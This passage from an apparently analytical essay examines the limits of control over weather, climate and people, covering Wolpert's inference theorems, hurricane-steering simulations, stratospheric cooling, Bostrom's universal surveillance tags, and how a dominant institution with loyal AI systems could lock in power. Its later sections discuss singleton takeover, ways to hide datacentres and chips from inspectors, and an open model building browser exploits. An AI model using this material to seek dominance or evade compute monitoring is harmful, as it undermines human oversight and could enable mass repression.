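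Engineers handle fast events by putting the controller next to them. A car's airbag fires on a signal from a sensor in the same car, and a circuit breaker trips without a signal from the power company. A planetary system could design and install millions of local controllers like these, but it would have to let them act without checking each decision. Some events are too fast even for a local controller. A nuclear explosion releases most of its energy in about a millionth of a second, in which light travels only 300 metres, so a controller would have to act before the bomb goes off.

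The same growth can also help a controller. If small changes in the weather double every day, a push made ten days early has about a thousand times the effect of one made on the final day. Several proposals for steering storms use this idea. An early push needs less energy, but it requires a much harder forecast, because the controller has to know ten days ahead which push to make.

### A controller inside the world it controls

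More sensors, faster links and stronger actuators would help with all of these requirements, but they wouldn't overcome David Wolpert's limits on devices that are part of the world they predict.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an *inference device* as anything that its user can set up in different ways and that then gives a yes-or-no answer. The definition covers both a telescope with its astronomer and a computer that predicts the weather. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is this the value?"

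For every device, there is a question it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, constructs one roughly as follows, assuming for simplicity that the laws of physics are deterministic and never turn two different states into the same one:

1. At nine o'clock somebody asks the machine a question, and at eleven it displays "yes" or "no".
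2. List every possible state of the universe at eleven in which the display reads "yes", whatever the question was.
3. Use the laws of physics to work out what each of these states will have become by noon. This gives a second list.
4. Let the question at nine be "Will the state of the universe at noon be missing from the second list?"

If the machine displays "yes", the universe is on the first list at eleven and on the second at noon, so the correct answer was "no". If it displays "no", the universe is on neither list, so the correct answer was "yes".

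This holds even if the machine knows the position of every particle, has unlimited computing power and has the correct answer stored in its program. It doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. A second machine might answer the question correctly, but the two together count as a larger device, and there is another question that this larger device can't answer. In the Scientific American article *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said this kind of limit had always seemed pretty obvious, though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions.

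Wolpert's result about two devices is more relevant to rival AI systems. Suppose the setup of one device doesn't restrict the setup of the other. Someone asks the first whether the second will answer "yes", and the second whether the first will answer "no". The first is right only if their answers match, and the second only if they differ, so they can't both be right. This means no two such devices can each be guaranteed to predict the other.

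The limits also apply to control. In Wolpert's definition, a device controls a quantity if its user can set it up both to force the quantity to any chosen value and to report that value correctly. Control is therefore at least as demanding as inference. No device can control its own answer in this sense, and no two independent devices can control each other.

The strongest ability Wolpert defines is *strong inference*. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any possible set-up and correctly report the answer the other will then give, much as one computer can run any program written for another. If A strongly infers B and B strongly infers C, then A strongly infers C. If two devices strongly inferred each other, each would therefore strongly infer itself. This is impossible because no device can be guaranteed to correctly answer "Will your answer be no?" So at most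 one device in any universe can strongly infer all the others, which is among the results Wolpert jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem".

The theorem allows at most one such device, and there may be none, so it doesn't prove that one AI system must come to dominate the rest. A singleton would have to stop its rivals, but it could do that without perfectly predicting their every answer.

The theorems also don't rule out knowing a great deal about the planet. Wolpert proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, and he writes that the limits are often irrelevant in practice. For example, a submarine's location doesn't depend on what a distant computer is about to display, unless the crew can see the display and react to it.

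Near-perfect mutual prediction is harder to assess, but Wolpert proves a limit for two devices that each have two equally likely set-ups, chosen independently. If their predictions of each other are scored from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, the product of the two scores can't exceed 1/4. For example, both devices can score 1/2 if each answers one question about the other perfectly and guesses at a second.

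That ceiling is low because each device has so few set-ups. If each had 100 equally likely set-ups and used only two to predict the other device's answers, the contradiction would arise only when both were set to predict each other in conflicting ways. Both could then score 0.99, which means predicting the other's answer correctly 99.5 percent of the time.

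## Acting on weather and climate

A controller that can measure and forecast the weather still needs an actuator strong enough to change it. A single hurricane shows how much strength that could take. NOAA starts from the rain that an average hurricane produces, 1.5 centimetres a day inside a circle 665 kilometres in radius. Water vapour gives off about 2.5 million joules of heat for each kilogram that condenses:

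- Rain: π × (665,000 m)² × 0.015 m × 1,000 kg/m³ = 2.1 × 10^13 kilograms a day
- Heat: 2.1 × 10^13 kg × 2.5 × 10^6 J/kg = 5.2 × 10^19 joules a day
- Power: 5.2 × 10^19 J ÷ 86,400 s = 6.0 × 10^14 watts

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules a year for the first time in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. That is an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts, and one hurricane releases heat about 30 times as fast as humanity uses energy.

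Most of this heat lifts air inside thunderstorms or escapes at the top of the storm. PBS's *Hurricane Power* quotes an estimate that only about half a percent drives the winds. That is still 3 × 10^12 watts, not far below the average output of all the world's power stations, and a machine that opposed the winds directly would have to supply that much power for days.

Sunlight is a large enough source of power, and mirrors or shades could redirect it. But a hurricane runs on heat that the sea has stored over months. Each square metre of tropical sea absorbs roughly 200 watts of sunlight on average, so blocking all of it would take about 12 days to cool the top 50 metres of water by one degree. Forecasters can't predict where a hurricane will be in 12 days, so the shades would have to cover much of the sea it might cross. Controlling weather by brute force is therefore infeasible for now, and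 a weather controller would need to use small pushes that the atmosphere amplifies.

### Control through instability

The mathematician John von Neumann, whose team made the first computer weather forecasts in 1950, expected that the weather's instability would allow small interventions to steer it. The physicist Freeman Dyson later recalled a lecture in which von Neumann proposed that meteorologists would predict stable atmospheric processes and control unstable ones. Computers would find where unstable motions begin, and aircraft with smoke generators would fly there to push them in the desired direction. Dyson thought this was a mistake because releasing smoke into a chaotic flow would replace one unpredictable outcome with another.

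Dyson's objection is a good one against a single puff, but it is weaker against a controller that measures the result and pushes again. In the toy example of the logistic map, tiny repeated adjustments hold a chaotically varying number steady. The American meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed controlling the whole planet's weather this way in his 2002 article *Controlling the global weather*. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) summarises his idea as a feedback problem, in which small, carefully designed disturbances steer the atmosphere toward a desired outcome. The actuators Hoffman suggested included aircraft condensation trails, mirrors in orbit and wind turbines run as fans.

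Hoffman and his colleagues then used 4D-Var, a data assimilation method, to find the small change in the starting state that would most reduce the damage from a simulated hurricane. The method is normally used to fit a simulation to observations.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier studies compared a controlled simulation with an uncontrolled one and treated the uncontrolled run as the truth, even beyond the time when anyone could have forecast it. This makes control look easier than it is, and the paper concludes that such experiments can't robustly find the small interventions that exploit chaos. A fair test has to limit the controller to information available when it acts.

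### Practice on three numbers

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, designed a test that does this. They used Lorenz's 1963 model of a heated fluid, which has only three variables. A plot of its path looks like a butterfly's two wings. The state circles one wing for a while and then crosses to the other at times that are hard to predict. The controller's task was to keep it on one wing, as follows:

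1. One run of the model serves as the real atmosphere. The controller never sees it directly.
2. Every eight time steps, the controller receives readings of the three variables with a typical random error of 1.4.
3. Data assimilation combines the readings with three parallel forecasts, which brings the error down to about 0.3.
4. The controller extends the forecasts by about 300 steps, or four circuits of a wing. If all three stay on the wing, it does nothing.
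5. If any forecast crosses, the controller compares it with one that stays. The difference between the two gives the direction of a small push, which the controller applies to the "real" atmosphere at each of the next seven steps.
6. New readings arrive and the cycle starts again.

Pushes around 3 percent as large as the typical measurement error were enough to keep the system on its wing for 8,000 steps, or more than a hundred circuits. Random pushes didn't work. Control also rarely worked with forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits, probably because a change of wings takes about 2.3 circuits and the controller detected it too late.

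Many of the pushes were unnecessary, because the system would not have crossed anyway. Small unnecessary pushes did little harm, but large ones made control worse. Other pushes failed to prevent the predicted crossing. Miyoshi and Sun found that these apparent failures were essential when the pushes were small, because their effects added up over several cycles.

The pushes were stronger than the figure of 3 percent suggests. While the controller was active, it pushed at nearly every step, and a push of 0.05 was almost 9 percent of the distance the controlled system moved in one step. The controller could also change all three numbers that described the system's state, whereas an aircraft can reach only a few cubic kilometres of an atmosphere that takes 10^12 numbers to describe on a kilometre grid.

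### Simulated storms and the machines they would need

Sawada and colleagues were the first to apply this kind of experiment to a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone, on a five-kilometre grid covering a square 2,000 kilometres wide. Their method, *ensemble Kalman control*, uses data assimilation but treats a desired value as if it were a measurement. The storm's central pressure was about 955 hectopascals, and a weaker storm has a higher pressure. Each hour, the controller ran 100 parallel forecasts one hour ahead and assimilated a false reading of 960 hectopascals. It then calculated which changes to the current state of the air would produce that pressure.

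The researchers let the controller remove water vapour only from the lowest layer of air, within 500 kilometres of the eye, and kept only its most effective changes. The controller mostly dried the air about 250 kilometres from the centre, which reduced the moisture reaching the ring of tall clouds around the eye. Over three days this raised the central pressure by about 3 hectopascals and cut the strongest winds by about 5 metres a second (University of Tokyo, 2026). The method failed when the researchers restricted the changes to the smallest set of places. They tested only one simulated storm and left measuring the method's success rate to later work.

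The area dried at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres. A 2022 study by Hlywiak and Nolan had found that weakening a cyclone by cooling the sea would take an area of the order of 100,000 square kilometres, and judged the idea futile. The new method is far more economical, but the push is still enormous:

- Air in the lowest 500 metres over 1,000 square kilometres: about 5.8 × 10^11 kilograms
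- Water to remove, at 0.5 grams per kilogram: 290,000 tonnes each hour
- Heat released by condensing it: about 200 gigawatts

That is only a three-thousandth of the heat from an average hurricane, so a relatively small intervention can have a large effect. But no machine can extract 290,000 tonnes of water from the air in an hour and then move to another part of the storm. Sawada and colleagues suggest spreading a chemical film on the sea instead, which would have to cut evaporation by 25 to 50 percent. Films have cut it by up to 50 percent in ideal conditions, but a cyclone's waves would probably tear them apart. The simulated controller also received hourly readings from about a million points in and around the storm, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres a second, which no existing network comes close to providing.

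In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) used Aurora, an AI weather model, to try moving a hurricane instead of weakening it. They looked for places upstream where small differences grow fastest and changed the simulated air there once. A change made seven days before Hurricane Sandy's 2012 landfall shifted its simulated track by about 322 kilometres. In the model, similar changes made the worst of the 2021 Texas freeze about 10 degrees milder and reduced the moisture carried by a 2022 storm system by about 5 percent.

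These changes covered small areas but were strong, warming the air by 6.7 to 10.4 degrees at two or three places to imitate cloud seeding. Seeding heats air mainly by making supercooled droplets (water still liquid below its freezing point) turn to ice. Freezing one gram of water in each kilogram of air warms the air by only about a third of a degree. Clouds rarely contain more than a few grams per kilogram, so the warming from seeding would probably be several times too small. Heating even a block of air 100 kilometres square and one kilometre deep by eight degrees would take about 8 × 10^16 joules, more energy than humanity uses in an hour. Huang and colleagues accept that how to make such changes is an open question.

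Delivering energy in the right form can be harder than supplying it. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2025) searched for wind changes in a single grid cell that would reduce rain from a simulated cloud, without assuming any way to make them. If the model's usual units apply, the largest change allowed was a sudden wind of roughly 25 metres a second in a cell 500 metres wide. This would give the air in the cell about as much energy as 500 litres of petrol contain. Burning that much petrol is easy, but nobody has a device that can turn the energy into one smooth gust half a kilometre across.

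Japan's national research agency, JST, is funding much of this work under a programme that aims to show by 2050 that weather modification is feasible. JST's *Progress Report* describes simulations in which aircraft and ships seed clouds outside the ring around a cyclone's eye, and the cyclone weakens two to three days later. *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control for spatially localized suppression* (Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that weakens extremes in simplified flows better than ensemble Kalman control does, with interventions of similar or smaller size, but describes deliberate control of extreme weather as "far from operational practice".

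### When a push works only in the model

A system that uses a weather model to search for effective interventions may find ones that work only because of errors in the model. Ueyama and colleagues tested this with GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, on all 219 extreme rain events of 2022 that passed their threshold. They first applied a method that other researchers had developed to make such models produce wrong forecasts. It removed almost all the rain from the target region, and in some cases no extra rain fell anywhere nearby, so the water had vanished, which can't happen in the real atmosphere.

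Ueyama and colleagues then designed a method that keeps its changes close to weather patterns the model has learned. It reduced the rain by less than the earlier method and moved some of it to neighbouring regions. They regard this displacement as a sign that the simulation is physically sensible, but it also means that keeping one province dry may flood the next.

The same doubt applies to the Sandy result, since AI weather models tend to get the growth of small disturbances wrong. It also applies to a result for the 2018 typhoon Jebi. *Control simulation experiments using a differentiable global climate model* (Nakano, Nasuno and Kodama, 2026) moved a forecast of the typhoon toward a chosen target by changing temperatures in NeuralGCM, which did worst of four models in a test of whether small errors grow quickly enough. The evidence would be much stronger if an intervention found in one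 of these models also worked in a physics-based model that simulates storm clouds directly.

### Pushes and errors grow together

Chaos makes a small push powerful, but it amplifies the controller's mistakes about the present weather at the same time. Suppose a push changes the state by δ and the estimate of the state is wrong by ε. If both grow at the rate λ, then after time t

size of the push's effect ÷ size of the error = (δ × e^(λt)) ÷ (ε × e^(λt)) = δ ÷ ε

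Waiting longer makes the effect larger but no easier to distinguish from forecast error. Official five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane positions are off by very roughly 300 kilometres on average, and seven-day forecasts are off by more. A 322-kilometre shift in one seven-day forecast is therefore no larger than the usual error, and someone who tried to use it to steer a storm away from New York might steer it there instead.

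Even when nobody knows which track a storm will take, a push can still be worth making if it improves the odds by moving most of the possible tracks the same way. Testing whether it does requires many simulations with the push and many without it, starting from all the states that fit the measurements. Huang and colleagues propose this kind of comparison as a later step.

Interventions have the most effect when the weather is hardest to forecast. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) compares two ways of deciding when to intervene in a toy model of the jet stream with seasons and random noise. One method acts when small differences are growing fast, and the other acts when a dangerous pattern becomes likely. Dangerous patterns tended to become likely when differences were growing fast, so both methods would have the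 controller act when its forecasts were least reliable.

The solution is to measure and push repeatedly, as Miyoshi and Sun's controller did. The readings have to arrive at least as fast as the data-rate theorem requires, and they have to be free of tampering. Ueyama and colleagues cite work showing that false data equivalent to tampering with one weather satellite can misdirect an AI forecast. A hostile state that could do this might cause a weather controller to push the wrong way.

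Even a perfectly informed controller would struggle to keep part of the atmosphere on a chosen course. Data assimilation repeatedly adjusts a model toward the real weather, and Miyoshi (2026) describes weather control as its mathematical counterpart, which would repeatedly push the real weather toward a chosen forecast. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (Sawada, 2026) concludes from this parallel that controlling the global weather would require changes nobody can make, because forecasters have to make large changes to a global model's simulated air all over the world to keep it in step with the real weather.

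Sawada therefore considers a controller that acts only inside one region. Differences between the real and the desired weather keep growing outside the region and drift in. He estimates the time for which control can last as

T ≈ (1 ÷ λ) × ln[(γ + λ) × E_in ÷ (b × E_out)]

Here λ is the rate at which differences grow outside, γ is the rate at which the actuators shrink them inside, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. E_in and E_out are the starting differences inside and outside. Making the actuators twice as strong doubles γ, but because of the logarithm this adds at most the time the outside differences take to double. If they double in a day, doubling the number of aircraft adds at most one day.

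Sawada tested the idea on 100 pairs of simulated chaotic flows. Actuators spread over the whole area could make the two flows in a pair converge if they were dense and strong enough. The same actuators confined to a small square worked only briefly before differences from outside the square spread in and dominated. The best target flows were those that differed from the natural flow only inside the square. An isolated rain cloud might offer such a target. A hurricane's track is a much harder target because it depends mostly on the surrounding winds. Sawada concludes that a controller would have to keep switching to whichever good outcome was still within reach, rather than choosing the weather in advance.

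### Why cloud seeding is hard to judge

People have seeded clouds since the 1940s. They usually release silver iodide, whose crystals resemble ice, so that supercooled droplets freeze onto them and grow heavy enough to fall. This requires a suitable cloud to exist already. China runs the world's largest programme and the United Arab Emirates also has one, but the size of a programme isn't evidence that seeding works.

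The effect of cloud seeding is hard to establish because nobody can observe what a seeded cloud would have done if left alone. In October 1947, American researchers dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was heading out to sea. The storm then turned and struck Georgia. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel laureate behind the project, believed the seeding had turned it, but later analysis suggested the turn had begun before the aircraft arrived.

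For two decades, Project Stormfury also struggled to distinguish the effects of seeding from natural changes in hurricanes. In September 1961, an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eye. When crews seeded Hurricane Debbie in 1969, its winds fell by about 30 percent on one day and 15 percent on another. Researchers eventually learned that hurricanes contain little supercooled water for silver iodide to freeze, and that the winds in many unseeded hurricanes weaken temporarily as a new ring of cloud replaces the old one. The researchers had expected seeding to weaken the winds in the same way.

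Randomized trials can distinguish the effect of seeding from natural variation, but rainfall varies so much that they need many storms. Suppose the standard deviation of rainfall across storms equals the average, and each storm has an even chance of being seeded. By a standard rule, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect requires about 16 ÷ (effect)² storms in each group, where the effect is the change in rainfall as a fraction of the average. The last column assumes 20 suitable storms a year.

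| True increase in rain | Storms needed in total | Years of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 130 | 6 |
| 20 percent | 800 | 40 |
| 10 percent | 3,200 | 160 |

Good forecasts of how much rain would fall without seeding would shorten these trials. If the forecasts explained three quarters of the variation in rainfall, a trial to detect a 10 percent effect would need 800 storms instead of 3,200. Better AI forecasts could therefore help researchers evaluate cloud seeding even if they did not make it more effective.

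The clearest evidence that seeding works comes from the SNOWIE experiment in Idaho in 2017, where natural snowfall was light enough for the effect of seeding to show. Aircraft released silver iodide along zigzag paths, and radar showed lines of snow forming downwind in the same pattern. Huang and colleagues call this the first unambiguous evidence of the whole chain from silver iodide to snow on the ground. On three occasions, seeding produced between about 120,000 and 340,000 tonnes of snow. An average hurricane drops at least 60,000 times the largest of these amounts in a day.

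### Steering an average

The climate is easier to control than the weather because the target is an average. Most proposals for cooling the planet involve spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes can have the same effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by roughly half a degree for about a year.

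Releasing sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere would reduce the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight by far more than the energy needed to lift the gas. Very roughly, ten million tonnes a year would reduce absorbed sunlight by one watt per square metre, or 5 × 10^14 watts in all, nearly as much power as a hurricane releases. Lifting that much to a height of 20 kilometres takes at least 2 × 10^15 joules, an average of 62 megawatts over a year. Aircraft would use many times more energy than this, and engineers would first have to build aircraft that could carry heavy loads so high. In 2020 the researcher Wake Smith estimated the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided.

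Nobody knows exactly how much cooling a tonne would produce, but a thermostat-like controller can correct for a wrong estimate without identifying why it was wrong. Suppose the initial estimate is that ten million tonnes a year will remove one degree of unwanted warming, but that amount removes only 0.7 degrees. The controller responds to the remaining 0.3 degrees by adding three million tonnes a year. That leaves 0.09 degrees, so it adds another 0.9 million. The total approaches 14.3 million tonnes a year, which is enough to remove the full degree.

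The real process would be much slower than the arithmetic suggests, because the ocean takes years to respond. The global average temperature also varies naturally by about a tenth of a degree from year to year. A controller that reacted strongly to every warm year would overshoot, because it would adjust again before its earlier changes had taken full effect.

Ben Kravitz, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues tested a controller of this kind in a full climate model in 2017. They simulated steeply rising carbon dioxide up to the end of the century and let the controller adjust sulphur dioxide injections once a year at four latitudes, two north of the equator and two south. It held three quantities near their 2020 levels: the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. By the end of the simulation it was injecting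 about 50 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly three times the amount released by the Pinatubo eruption.

A controller can steer these three quantities separately because particles released in the north mostly cool the north, and particles released farther from the equator cool the polar regions more. High-altitude winds soon spread the particles around the globe, so there are few other quantities to control. Yan Zhang, MacMartin and colleagues estimated in 2022 that varying the latitude and season of injection gives about six to eight meaningfully independent choices for a cooling of 1 to 1.5 degrees. By Ashby's law, that is too few to give each of 200 countries the climate it wants.

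Some goals also conflict. Sunlight drives evaporation, so reflecting enough of it to cancel the warming from carbon dioxide would leave the world with slightly less rain than before the warming. A controller using particles alone could restore the average temperature or the average rainfall, but not both. Reflecting sunlight also would not remove the carbon dioxide that is making the sea more acidic.

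Stopping would be dangerous because the particles fall out within a year or two, while the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. If the particles had been offsetting 1.5 degrees of warming, roughly one degree could return within ten years, several times the present rate of warming. A break of a few months would matter much less, because many of the particles would still be in the air, and another country with suitable aircraft could take over.

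### The verdict on steering the weather

No foreseeable technology could control the weather at will, and some kinds of control will probably remain impossible even for a far more capable AI. For example, nobody could arrange in May for a province to get rain on a chosen day in July, because large weather patterns can be predicted only two or three weeks ahead. A controller could keep acting until July, but it could only choose among the outcomes still achievable, and those might not include rain in that province on that day.

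Moving a hurricane's landfall is harder to rule out, because no known law of physics forbids it and the simulations suggest that the atmosphere can amplify a well-placed push thousands of times. An advanced AI could find better places to push and perhaps design machines to do it, so weakening or diverting some storms a few days ahead may become possible. Reliably choosing which of a thousand stretches of coast a storm hits would require forecasts far more accurate than today's and actuators that don't exist. Control over landfall would become much more credible if a controller with realistic sensors and a buildable machine could move storms in a physics-based model by more than the forecast error, and then do the same with real storms over the open sea.

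Cooling the whole planet is much closer to being practical. A rich state could probably begin releasing cooling particles within a decade or two without any advance in AI. It could not hide the particles from other countries' satellites or keep their effects off its own territory.

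## Watching and stopping people, factories and machines

Controlling people and machines is difficult because people can hide, lie and fight back. Chaos, which makes storms so hard to steer, hardly matters here, because an inspector who finds a secret weapons plant can close it without predicting anything more than a few hours ahead.

### A camera around every neck

In 2019 Bostrom described what a system for watching everyone might look like. He imagined that somebody discovers an easy way for one person to destroy a city. If one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, that is 8,300 of the world's 8.3 billion people. Police who stopped 99 percent of them would miss 83. They would have to stop 99.99 percent to expect fewer than one successful attack.

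In Bostrom's example, everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, an official (whom Bostrom ironically calls a "freedom officer") watches the recording. The official can question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Encrypting messages would not hide anyone's plans, because the cameras would film whatever the wearer typed. A milder version would tag only people on a list of heightened concern.

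Bostrom calculated that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year. He did not estimate that it would cost $140. At that price, covering today's population would cost $1.16 trillion a year, less than half of what governments spent on their armed forces in 2024.

He also warned that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and that people who know everything is recorded might become timid and conventional. He added that a world government able to impose it would be a single point of failure. Bostrom did not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall. An online essay against the proposal, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, had described the system as a one-size-fits-all antidote, but its author accepted a reader's objection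 that Bostrom presents only one consideration in its favour.

A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, but the system would take years to build. So Bostrom suggested building it in advance and leaving it mostly idle, though he conceded that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

Tags also can't stop a government that refuses to hand them out or is building the weapon itself. For those cases, Bostrom's plan needs a global authority strong enough to overrule states.

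### One loyal AI for each person

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers surveillance by machines instead of officials. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It also assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can make as many reliably loyal AI systems as it likes. The institution could then assign each person their own AI to watch them all the time, which would work at least as well as having a loyal human follow each person around.

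East Germany shows why loyalty matters. In 1989 its secret police had 91,000 staff and about 189,000 informants, together about one for every 60 citizens, but the state still collapsed that autumn. The regime had plenty of information about its opponents but too few people willing to use force for it. An institution that ran its army, power stations and factories with loyal machines would not depend on people's willingness to obey.

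Finnveden and colleagues think a watcher for each person would be much more extreme than necessary. They think a dominant institution would need to control only military capability and escape into space, where a rival could grow out of reach. It might also have to suppress ideas that could corrupt its own AI systems or help someone build better ones. A rival army would be hard to hide. A rival who wanted to destroy the institution instead would need a weapon with worldwide reach, because the institution could keep copies of everything important in many places. Preventing such an attack might still take extensive surveillance.

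Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a single hack could do more damage in a centralised world. They also point out that an AI may not understand what a more capable AI is doing. The institution might therefore have to keep its monitoring AIs as advanced as any others, possibly by banning better ones.

This argument covers only how an institution that has already defeated its rivals could keep power. It gives no reason to think that surveillance would let a country defeat its rivals in the first place.

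### The price of watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues argued that constant surveillance would be affordable, using a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably have at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, a year of surveillance would cost about $88,000 a person, or 626 times Bostrom's $140. For everyone on Earth it would cost $730 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's output.

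They expected the price to fall, and the price of AI has fallen very fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At a constant rate, closing the gap takes ln(626) ÷ ln(yearly factor) years, or two and a half years for a factor of 13. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare AI with older technologies, including batteries. The table shows how much the time needed to close the gap depends on which price is falling.

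| What gets cheaper | Rate of fall | Years to close a 626-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score (Roodman) | 13-fold a year | 2.5 |
| AI at a fixed test score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold a year | 3 to 4 |
| Computing hardware, fast historical rate | 300-fold a decade | 11 |
| Computing hardware, slow historical rate | 6-fold a decade | 36 |
| Lithium batteries | 13 percent a year | 45 |

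Finnveden and colleagues use the hardware rates, which are the fairer comparison for a fixed amount of computing. The faster rates apply to a fixed level of skill, and may mislead because a dominant institution that has to keep up with its rivals' AI can't keep using an old model. *The Price of Progress* reports that the total cost of running the tests has stayed flat or risen, because newer models use more computing.

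Most of the 626-fold gap comes from how closely the AI monitors people. At an illustrative rent of two dollars an hour per chip, the 100,000 chips needed to read a transcript of everything everyone says would cost about 20 cents per person each year. A small model with ten billion parameters could instead process one picture a second from each person's tag for 16 waking hours a day. If each picture took as much computation as 250 word fragments, one chip could monitor about 120 people. This would cost $146 per person each year, very close to Bostrom's figure, and the 69 million chips would use about 2 percent of the world's electricity. A small model would miss a good deal, so its owner might assign a brain-sized model to the most suspicious person in every thousand, which would add $88 to the average yearly cost per person.

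The supply of chips is also catching up. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) puts the upper bound at nearly two billion, or one for every four people. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) measures the growth in capacity to run such agents. If growth continued at that rate, the upper bound would pass one agent per person about a year later, though surveillance would then use all of those chips.

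Computing is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. Someone would still have to make 8.3 billion tags, keep them charged and connect them to a network, and roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home. The prices of lenses, batteries and radio masts fall far more slowly than the price of AI. Even with better software and cheaper equipment, police would take just as long to drive to a suspect's house, and a hostile government could still refuse to let them in.

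### Finding a large datacentre

A rival trying to build the world's most powerful AI currently needs a very large datacentre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI datacentre at $38 billion. Construction takes many months and is visible from above, and the site needs power lines or its own gas turbines. Analysts can estimate the datacentre's power capacity by counting the fans on its cooling equipment in satellite photographs.

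The heat is harder to hide than the building. Spread over a square kilometre, a gigawatt is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as strong as midday sunshine. An owner who put the chips in a tunnel would still have to get rid of it. Releasing it into a river that carries 100 cubic metres of water a second would warm the water by

10^9 W ÷ (100,000 kg/s × 4,200 J/kg per degree) = 2.4 degrees

An infrared satellite can detect a difference that large in clear weather. Sea water would dilute the heat faster, so a coastal tunnel is a better hiding place.

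Heat and power use show that a datacentre is running, but reveal little about whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The building looks much the same from above in either case, so inspectors need access to the machines. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account. If a forbidden project used 1 percent of the chips, the chance that a sample of 300 would include none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

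The method works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the fast memory they need, so counting chips at the factory is much easier than searching for them later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The American government could inspect most of this computing power by passing a law.

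Some chips already go unaccounted for. According to Stewart, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If each chip sold for $40,000, that would be 75,000 chips. The trade left traces in public statistics, which is encouraging for inspectors, but analysts found them only after the chips had moved.

### When the computing is small or scattered

A dangerous project may need much less than a gigawatt. Suppose it requires 10^26 calculations, the threshold above which a model counts as "frontier" under California's SB 53. A chip like Nvidia's H100 might do 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, so 29,000 of them could finish in 100 days. They would draw about 40 megawatts including cooling, which is ordinary for a commercial datacentre, and their heat would warm the same river by a tenth of a degree.

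Better training methods shrink the project further. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the same result would take 120 chips after five years, using 170 kilowatts in part of an office building. An owner of the monitoring system who fears competition can concentrate on large buildings, because a rival restricted to 120 chips will fall behind anyone who keeps building gigawatt sites. But an owner who fears one particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, has to search for smaller projects every year.

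Recent proposals for verifying AI treaties differ in how small a project they aim to detect. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They described six largely independent methods, including monitoring devices attached to the chips and programmes for whistleblowers, but warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, proposed a much stricter treaty the same year. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as seven electric kettles, and no satellite could pick them out, so inspectors would depend on sales records and informants.

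The chips do not have to be in one place. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on up to 112 chips spread over three continents. Training this way is less efficient, and investigators could look for the constant traffic between sites, but no single building stands out.

Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Once a developer has published such a model, people can copy it onto a memory stick. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A group with that model can do serious harm without a datacentre or a research programme.

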